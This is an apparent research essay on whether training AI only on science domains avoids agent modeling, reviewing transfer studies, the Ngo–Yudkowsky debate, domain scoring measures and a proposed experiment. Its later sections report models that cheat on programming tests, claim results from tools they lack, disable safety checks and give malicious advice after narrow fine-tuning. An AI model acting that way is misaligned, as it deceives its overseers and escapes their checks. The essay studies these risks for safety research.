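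*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate small language model on each of many cellular automaton rules. The models' inner layers were then frozen, and only new input and output layers were trained to predict moves in online chess games between strong players. Models trained on more complex rules tended to predict the moves better, with a correlation of 0.44 between complexity and accuracy. However, some of the most chaotic rules led to poor results, probably because they offered little structure to learn.

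The same models also learned to predict optimal moves in Nim. Most of them never got more than 20% right, so the researchers measured how quickly each model reached that level. This speed correlated with complexity at 0.63. Nim is a doubtful test of strategy, however, because a formula gives the best move.

A rough correction is possible here because Zhang and colleagues also used puzzles without opponents, in which shapes change color, rotate or move. The correlations were 0.73 for the easy puzzles and 0.39 for the hard ones, and those for both strategic games fall in between. Correlations don't measure savings in data, so they can't be used to calculate an excess, but they provide no evidence that complex automata helped with strategy in particular.

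In more recent experiments, training on automata also helped models learn human language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used small grids whose rules came from random neural networks. Every sequence followed a new rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids. The models trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

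The largest model trained on automata, with 3 billion parameters, matched an ordinary model 1.6 times as fast, using about 61 billion tokens in total instead of 98 billion tokens of web text. Replacing the automata with 1.6 billion tokens of English, almost ten times as much data, helped less. Web text is full of people with goals, so a researcher who used it as the strategic task without correcting for general improvement would conclude that automata teach a model a great deal about agents.

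A careless correction can be just as misleading. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple programs, such as ones that sort symbols or remove duplicates. The models then needed only 55% of the usual amount of natural language to reach the same loss, 67% of the usual code and 86% of the usual mathematics, which made them 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 times as data-efficient. If language represented the strategic tasks and mathematics the matched ones, this training would have an excess of 1.56, more than the 1.25 in the earlier example. But sorting symbols surely doesn't teach a model about people. Language and mathematics differ in too many other ways for one to serve as a control for the other.

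Even small differences between training tasks can matter. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, compared training models to track a stack, where the last item added is the first to leave, with training them to track a queue, where the first item added is the first to leave. Each kind of data made up about 1% of the training data and came before ordinary text. The stack data raised a 135-million-parameter model's score on one set of multi-step questions by 3.9 points out of 100, while the queue data left models worse off than no abstract data. The stack and queue models had almost the same loss on ordinary text.

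The stack helped only with questions in which each step depends on the previous answer, and had no consistent effect on questions that compare or combine separate facts. If the strategic tasks include chains such as "Anna thinks that Ben thinks the marble is in the box" while the matched tasks only compare facts, the stack could produce an excess above 1 even if the data contains no agents. Each matched task should therefore have as many dependent steps as its strategic counterpart.

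The timing of the stack data also mattered. Training on it before the text helped most, mixing it into the text helped much less, and adding it after the text gave no benefit. A researcher who adds a domain to a finished language model could therefore miss transfer that would appear in a model trained on the domain from the start.

Both groups also checked for trivial explanations. Jiang and colleagues found that shuffling the symbols within each sequence eliminated the gains in small models. Shinnick and colleagues found that shuffling the trained weights, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed much of the benefit. Any experiment that scores domains should include both controls, because otherwise a dataset could score highly just because training on it left the weights at a convenient size.

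### Mathematics, economics and games

Mathematics is the most important case for STEM AI, because the proposal assumes a system can become good at math without becoming good at dealing with people. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most models that succeeded in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects.

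They then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and another learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
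| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Planning problems in words (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar tasks (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The improvement in planning is the most relevant to agency. But the starting score was so low that the original model may often have failed to give its answers in the right format, and training on mathematics could have fixed that without improving its planning. The last row shows that transfer depends on the training method as well as the dataset. Training on the same questions improved one copy's performance on ordinary language tasks and badly damaged the other's, so a domain's transfer score must be reported with the training method.

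Huan and colleagues summarize transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tasks by the average percentage gain in mathematics. This ratio can become meaningless when the gain in mathematics is small. It was 741.5% for a third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, mainly because its planning score had risen from a very low base while its mathematics score had barely improved. Ratios of data savings are less vulnerable to this problem, because useless pretraining gives a saving of 1, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

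Transfer also occurs from games to mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, rewarding only the result. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4, nearly as much as all three games together.

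Some habits from the games also appeared in the model's mathematics. Late in training, it went through the possible cases in 72% of games and 71% of its solutions to mathematics problems. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Neither habit requires a model of another player. The researchers also tried fixed opponents to test whether the opponent matters. Playing against one that moved at random didn't help. Playing against a fixed language model helped less than self-play, because the model being trained learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then stopped improving.

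These comparisons show that a challenging opponent is useful, but a one-player game that becomes harder as the model improves might help in the same way. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on single-player visual games also improved performance in mathematics. So the gains probably come at least partly from practice at multi-step reasoning, which both mathematics and games require.

Of all domains, economics should help most with strategy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,800 economics problems. In ten simple games against itself, the rate at which the model reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player could do better by changing only their own move, rose from 59% to about 69%. Its win rate against GPT-4o-mini in a different set of games rose from 49% to 56%, but each version of the model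 played only 100 games, so chance could explain that difference.

This is closer to a positive control than to a test of science, because the training problems included game theory. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't always require modeling the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying is the better choice whatever the other player does, and the model betrayed in every trial after training. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places, so each has to predict where the other will go. The model reached an equilibrium in only 20% of trials of this game after training, up from 10%. Games like this one are better outcome measures for agent modeling.

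### Reasoning models and false beliefs

If mathematical reasoning and social reasoning use the same ability, models trained to reason at length should also be better at working out what people believe. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, using nine language models and three question sets. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and up to four layers of belief about belief. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three pairs of models, with the non-reasoning version first.

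| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without and with reasoning | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B without and with reasoning | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |

Gong and colleagues found that reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. They conclude that progress in mathematics and code doesn't fully carry over to social reasoning. More reasoning effort could also lower scores, as when OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort and 69.3% at its highest.

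The length limit is another possible explanation. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens where they could, and most of DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,048 tokens of English. Some models may have run out of space before answering. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could be because long reasoning confuses models, or because the model hadn't had room to finish.

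*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favorable to reasoning. It uses established psychological tests and altered versions of them, and argues that reasoning makes models' performance more robust. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model handle unfamiliar wording but doesn't improve its score on every benchmark.

Neither result cleanly measures transfer. The two versions of each Qwen3 model have the same weights and differ only in whether the model reasons before answering, so comparing their scores doesn't measure what training on mathematics added. The DeepSeek pair is a slightly better test because R1 had much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but its training also differed in other ways. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

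### Whether science and strategy need the same ability

These experiments stem from a disagreement about whether an AI could become excellent at science without also becoming good at taking power. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this in September 2021. Ngo pointed out that evolution prepared human brains very little for science but a lot for competing with other people. This suggested to Ngo that building an AI as good at science as Einstein would be much easier than building one that good at taking over the world. Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass humans without having goals about the real world. The language model GPT-3 seemed to be some evidence for this, because it could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

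Yudkowsky agreed that science might be easier in a broad sense, but replied that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can improve one without getting the other. He compared them to driving a red car and driving a blue car, where nobody can train a system to be very good at the first without making it able to do the second. He also noted that humans have no part of the brain for designing cars. They prove theorems with abilities that their ancestors used to chip handaxes and reason about each other, so he thought an AI's skill at proving theorems could carry over to reasoning about others.

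He allowed for some separation at lower levels. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it was about as intelligent as a "village idiot," but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. He also thought a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a deep search.

Eleni Angelou, who began studying AI models for science in 2022, came to agree with much of this. Angelou had expected science to be especially likely to make a model agentic because it involves forming hypotheses, planning experiments and judging the results. But following a recipe also takes persistence and a sense of what comes next, and Angelou found no good reason why science should be different. Angelou concluded, from argument rather than experiment, that abilities aren't separate from one another,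 and that science and taking power draw on much the same problem-solving.

The two sides predict different results for a model trained only on science. If the abilities are separate, the model should save a lot of data on the matched tasks but little on the strategic ones, so the excess should be well below 1. If they are the same ability, both savings should be large and the excess close to 1. Yudkowsky's view also suggests the saving on strategic tasks should grow as the model gets better at science. A researcher could check this by training on increasingly difficult proofs.

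The second possibility is a problem for the corrected score because, if general problem-solving is what makes an AI dangerous, dividing by the saving on matched tasks removes the effect a developer should worry about. Training on formal proofs could then give an excess of 1 and still produce a very capable strategist. The researcher should publish both the excess, as evidence of how much agent modeling the domain teaches, and the raw saving, as evidence of how much the domain helps with strategy by any route. The raw saving would also include the effects of any search the domain requires, even if the domain has no agents. Neither number measures whether a model has goals of its own.

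### Why models trained on the internet can't settle the dispute

Almost all of the experiments on mathematics, economics and theory of mind started from models already trained on a large part of the internet, including millions of arguments, negotiations and stories about mistaken beliefs. If such a model bargains better after extra training on mathematics, the training may have taught it to bargain, or may only have taught it to check its work and so make better use of what it had already learned.

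Huan and colleagues' results support the second explanation. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations much less than imitation did, yet it preserved or improved performance on a wider range of tasks. We would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly brought out existing abilities, although the researchers didn't test that directly.

A lack of transfer is equally hard to interpret. If extra training on mathematics doesn't help a model with false-belief questions, the two abilities may be separate, or the model may already have learned from the internet most of what mathematics could have taught it. For example, a fresh model might need 10 million examples to learn the task, a model trained on mathematics 2 million, and a model trained on the internet 100,000, with or without mathematics. Comparing only the two internet-trained models would suggest that mathematics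 doesn't help with the task, even though it reduces the number of examples a fresh model needs by a factor of five.

The experiments with cellular automata avoid this problem when the model is tested straight after training on the automata, as in the work by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers could do the same with fluid simulations, crystals and machine-generated proofs, as long as the proofs come from a rule-based program and not a language model.

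Model size is the harder obstacle. If a small network learned fluid dynamics and got no better at poker, that would be weak evidence about Yudkowsky's claim, which mainly concerns systems at the level of a great scientist. Testing the claim at that level would mean training a very capable model on science alone, which Angelou thinks won't happen without a dramatic change in how developers build AI.

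## Checking the scores and ranking the domains

A developer who scores a domain in all five ways can get conflicting answers. Machine-generated proofs, for example, describe no agents, but predicting them takes a lot of search. Before deciding which score to trust, the developer needs to know whether the measures work. Psychologists test their measures of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty, by checking whether different measures of a trait agree and whether the scores predict something that matters. For STEM AI, the scores should predict whether a trained model pursues goals of its own.

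### Whether different methods agree

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that a test score reflects the testing method as well as the trait. It cites a study in which schoolchildren rated each other. Their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The children's ratings probably reflected a general impression of each classmate.

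Researchers separate trait from method by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores for the same trait from two different methods should correlate clearly above zero. They should also correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method, and more strongly than scores for different traits measured by the same method. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

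For scientific domains, the traits could be agent-modeling demand and search demand, and the methods could be comparing predictors and probing networks. Suppose a researcher finds these correlations across many domains:

| | Gain from assuming a goal | Gain from adding search | Probe for agents' goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding search | 0.5 | | |
| Probe for agents' goals | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
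| Probe for look-ahead | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

These invented numbers meet the first three requirements, because the two measures of each trait correlate at 0.7 and nothing else correlates above 0.5. If the two gains correlated at 0.8 instead, they would mostly reflect the method. Testing the fourth requirement takes at least three traits. How hard a domain is to predict would be a useful third trait, since an agent-modeling score is more likely to measure that by mistake than anything else.

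Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence that failed in a similar way, because it didn't measure a separate social ability. Its sense-of-humor section correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension section of a general intelligence test, but at only about 0.3 with two other sections on social intelligence.

AI benchmarks have similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and in some cases sharing an answer format affected agreement more than sharing a concept. One social bias benchmark's rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't always mean a bad test, because two benchmarks can define a concept in different but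 reasonable ways. The same caution applies to the description share and the goal-prediction gain, since the first counts text about agents and the second depends on how agents behave.

The nine reference datasets are too few for this check, because a rank correlation across nine items must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The extremes are also too easy to rank, since counting English words would put conversation at the top and fluids at the bottom. An adequate test would need dozens of domains, most of them between those extremes.

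### Comparing the five measures

The table treats each measure as a test for agent modeling. A domain that requires search but has no agents therefore counts as a false positive for the search test, even if the test measured search correctly.

| Measure | What raises the score | Data it accepts | Cost | Usable before training? | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
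| Description share | Text about agents | Text | Low | Yes | Electrons that "want" to pair up | Chess records |
| Goal-prediction gain | Behavior that goals help to predict | Any data with both goal-based and goal-free models | Moderate | Yes | Evolved sequences compared with random guessing | Negotiations, because goal-based models of them are poor |
| Search test | Accuracy gained by adding search | Data where a program can score candidate answers | Moderate to high | On small trial models | Formal proofs | Nim, where a formula replaces search |
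| Probes | Goals, beliefs or plans that a network represents | Any data with suitable labels | High | On small trial models | Outdated photographs that look like false beliefs | Abilities that appear only in larger models |
| Transfer | Faster learning of strategic tasks | Any data a network can train on | High | On small trial models | General skills such as remembering symbols | Models that already learned strategy elsewhere |

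A developer could start with the description share and the goal-prediction gain, which don't require training a large network, then use the measures that take more compute on domains that look acceptable. A domain that already scores high may not be worth testing further.

### A provisional ranking

Nobody has run all five measures on the nine datasets, so the scores below are reasoned judgments, not measurements. They run from 0 (little or nothing) to 3 (a lot), and a dash means the measure doesn't apply. A range means the score depends on which comparison or version of the dataset the researcher uses. The averages use the top of each range and leave out the dashes.

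| Dataset | Description share | Goal-prediction gain | Probes | Transfer | Search | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulations | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Crystal structures and energies | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Protein sequences | – | 0–2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Machine-generated formal proofs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Virus sequences | – | 0–3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 3 |
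| Animal movement tracks | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Human-written mathematics papers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Chess game records | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1–3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Human conversation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |

Any agreement between the columns shows only that the judgments are consistent. It isn't evidence that the measures are valid.

For protein sequences, the disagreement arises because natural selection can look like a goal when the only comparison is random guessing. The probe score is 1 because a careless researcher could mistake a network's representation of fitness for a goal.

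Virus sequences have the widest range because adding a growth equation to the goal-free model could lower the gain from 3 to 0. Their transfer score is 1 because the virus and its hosts adapt to each other, so a network trained on these sequences might learn something that helps it predict an opponent who adapts.

For formal proofs, the difference between the search score and the others is probably real. The gain is above zero because every step in the proofs that Trinh and colleagues generated helps to reach the conclusion. Assuming that a proof is directed at its conclusion should therefore help to predict its steps. A probe for later steps could succeed for the same reason.

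None of the scores for mathematics papers is 0 or 3, because the papers combine an abstract subject with human authors. Replacing them with machine-generated proofs would remove the human authors but keep the search. Nobody knows whether agents or search contribute more to the risk, so it is unclear whether this would be safer.

### Why the highest score should decide

Formal proofs look safer than mathematics papers by average score, because their four low scores offset the 3 for search. If search does lead to a mesa-optimizer, low scores on the other four measures don't make one less likely. The average also depends on how many versions of each measure the researcher includes. Adding five more measures on which formal proofs score 0 would halve their average without changing anything about the proofs.

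A more cautious rule is to judge each domain by its highest score. This suits a safety decision because wrongly accepting a domain could produce a model with dangerous goals, which is much worse than the developer losing a dataset by wrongly rejecting one.

The same reasoning applies to a mixture of datasets. If 99% of the training data is fluid simulations and 1% is conversation, the weighted average of their highest scores is 0.03. But a small part of the data can have a large effect. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models could learn reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, when just 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained it. The developer should therefore score each dataset separately.

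This rule produces more false alarms as the number of measures grows. If each of five independent measures has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless domain, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A developer can reduce false alarms by deciding in advance how to recheck a high score. For protein and virus sequences, the recheck would use a better goal-free model. If the gain fell to 0, each domain's highest score would be 1. Formal proofs would stay at 3, since a better goal-free model wouldn't reduce the search they require.

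A measure should also pass its controls before a low score counts in a domain's favor. The description share gives chess a 0, so a low share can't show that a domain has no agents. A high share is still a reason for concern. A dash means only that nobody could apply the measure, so it shouldn't be read as a 0.

### Whether a low score predicts a model without goals

Measures can agree with each other and still fail to predict behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' questionnaire answers about themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses to other prompts. The two diverged, so the questionnaire predicted the models' behavior poorly.

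For domain scores, there is already a counterexample to the simplest prediction, that a low score means no optimizer. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks only to predict the next observation in sequences from simple dynamical systems. The data had no agents in it, and each sequence followed its own rule. The networks learned to fit a small model to each sequence as they read it. In the simplest case, this means looking for the matrix Φ that minimizes

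L(Φ) = ½ Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

where sₜ is the observation at time t and the sum covers the sequence so far. The network uses the fitted Φ to predict what comes next. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that the trained networks do this by gradient descent, spread across several layers. A probe could also recover the previous observation from the first layer's output, as the theory predicts, since the network has to pair each observation with the next one.

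Von Oswald and colleagues call this process a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues, because it searches for a good solution. But its objective is to predict the current sequence well, which is what the researchers trained the network to do. That objective doesn't appear to favor one state of the outside world over another. A fluid dataset whose viscosity varies between simulations might produce a similar process, even though the dataset scores 0. So at best, a low score could predict that a model won't contain an optimizer with goals about the world.

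### Bad behavior from narrow training

Training methods and small amounts of later training may affect a model's behavior more than the domain does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

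Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in eight other subjects, including mathematics and science. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers per subject. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank when someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas.

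Right and wrong answers to the same science questions presumably describe agents about equally often, so their description shares should be almost the same. But only the wrong answers made the model malicious, which is a problem for domain scores. A developer would have to check both whether the data is correct and how much agent modeling it demands.

Naturally occurring mistakes may be less dangerous than synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues also trained models on incorrect mathematics solutions written by people and found almost no misalignment as long as the models stayed coherent. The misalignment from synthetic answers was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers.

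Reinforcement learning can produce similar effects. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in several subjects, and it became broadly misaligned in many of them. In a separate experiment, a model from the same family learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to disable safety checks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that the problem can arise in realistic training. Khalifa and Khan found that reinforcement learning made cheating more common and spread it beyond the original tasks.

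A STEM AI could have the same incentive without any data about people. If developers reward it for proofs that a checker accepts, it may learn to exploit a bug in the checker. None of the domain scores would reveal this problem, because the fault is in the reward.

None of these studies tested whether the models contained optimizers with goals of their own, and harmful behavior alone doesn't settle that.

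### How far this applies to models trained only on science

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that had already been trained on a large part of the internet. Whether it applies to models without that training depends on why emergent misalignment happens.

Wang and colleagues think models learn many kinds of characters from their original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. They found an internal feature that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in other models to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of such directions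 throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. If this explanation is right, a model trained only on fluids and crystals would have learned no malicious characters for fine-tuning to strengthen, so keeping agents out of the data would help.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad behavior spreads to inputs similar to the fine-tuning data, much as any other learned behavior would, rather than because the model takes on an evil character. A fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. On this account, bad behavior could also spread in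 a model that knows nothing about people.

The closest test used a small network trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, gave each task two valid kinds of answer, such as the first or last step in a sequence, and arbitrarily labeled one "misaligned." They trained the network to give the other kind, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain. The network then gave misaligned answers in other domains too, mostly on the same task.

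For the hardest task, increasing the misaligned share of the original training data from 32.5% to 100% also raised the later spread across domains from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

A bad habit can therefore spread without any characters in the training data. But choosing the first step instead of the last isn't malicious, and the experiment doesn't show that a science-only model would try to harm people. It's more likely that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of proof would also cheat on others. Better pretraining data may not prevent this, since Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

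### An experiment that could test the conjecture

No published experiment has tested whether domains that demand more agent modeling produce models with more goals of their own. A researcher could test this by training identical networks from scratch on each of the nine datasets, using the same amount of computing power. For each dataset, some networks would learn by prediction and others by reinforcement learning. The researcher would publish the datasets' scores before training, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

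Reinforcement learning needs a task in which actions have consequences. A network could learn to calm a simulated fluid by adjusting a jet, or to lower a crystal's energy by moving its atoms. Adding actions changes the task, and therefore the domain, so the researcher would have to score both versions. The researcher could also train some networks with rewards only for each accurate prediction. Comparing these networks with the others would help show whether any difference comes from using rewards or from having to plan ahead.

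The nine datasets differ in so many ways that agent modeling might not explain the differences between the networks. The researcher should add matched pairs, such as chess games between people and games of random legal moves. Both kinds of game follow the same rules, but only the first has players who are trying to win. Tracks of wolves and drifting buoys would make another pair.

After training, every network would need the same test. The researcher could give each one new input and output layers, train it briefly on a simple grid game, and do the same with an untrained network for comparison. Then the researcher would change the game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to reach a coin in a fixed place. When the coin was elsewhere, an agent could still avoid obstacles and navigate skillfully, but to the wrong place. Similar behavior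 in the grid game would suggest that a network was pursuing something other than the intended goal.

A network that fails the game might have goals but lack the skill to achieve them, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns about. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) partly addresses it by comparing a model's performance with the best its abilities allow. If random play earns 20 points and a network earns 50 when its abilities would allow 60, its score is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75. This allows a fairer comparison between networks with different abilities.

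The researcher should also look inside the networks for plans and test whether changing a plan changes what the network does, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban. Their network formed plans even in levels with extra boxes or no player, which would be hard to explain as memorized habits. It would also make a good positive control, because if the tests couldn't find planning there, finding none in the other networks would be weak evidence that they don't plan.

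The researcher would have to classify any optimizer they found by its objective, because the conjecture concerns optimizers that choose the network's own outputs for their later effects. An optimizer that fits a model to the current sequence, like those von Oswald and colleagues studied, wouldn't support the conjecture, and neither would one that works out a chess player's next move only to predict it. Rajcic and Søgaard would object that the result still depends on which goals the researcher thinks to test for, so the researcher should also publish the list of goals in advance.

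The conjecture would gain support if these optimizers were more common in networks trained on high-scoring domains, and in networks trained on the half of each matched pair that contains agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that rewards can turn machinery for predicting agents into machinery for acting. If the difference appeared only after reinforcement learning, that would fit this argument, and keeping agents out of the data would matter mainly for developers who use reinforcement learning.

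If reinforcement learning produced such optimizers equally often in every domain, and prediction produced almost none, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture. The developer should then worry about the training method rather than the subject. If the optimizers instead appeared more often in domains that require more search, with formal proofs producing more of them than conversation, agent modeling would be the wrong thing to measure.

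If no network developed goals, the result would be hard to interpret, because the networks might have been too small. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI training. At that size, training three networks by each method on all nine datasets would take about 1.1 million H100 hours, before adding any matched pairs. Training much smaller networks would be more feasible, but the results would be weaker evidence about powerful systems.

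Even a large experiment would give only weak assurance about any single domain. If none of six networks trained on fluids developed goals, the true rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the researcher would need to train 59 networks and find goals in none of them.
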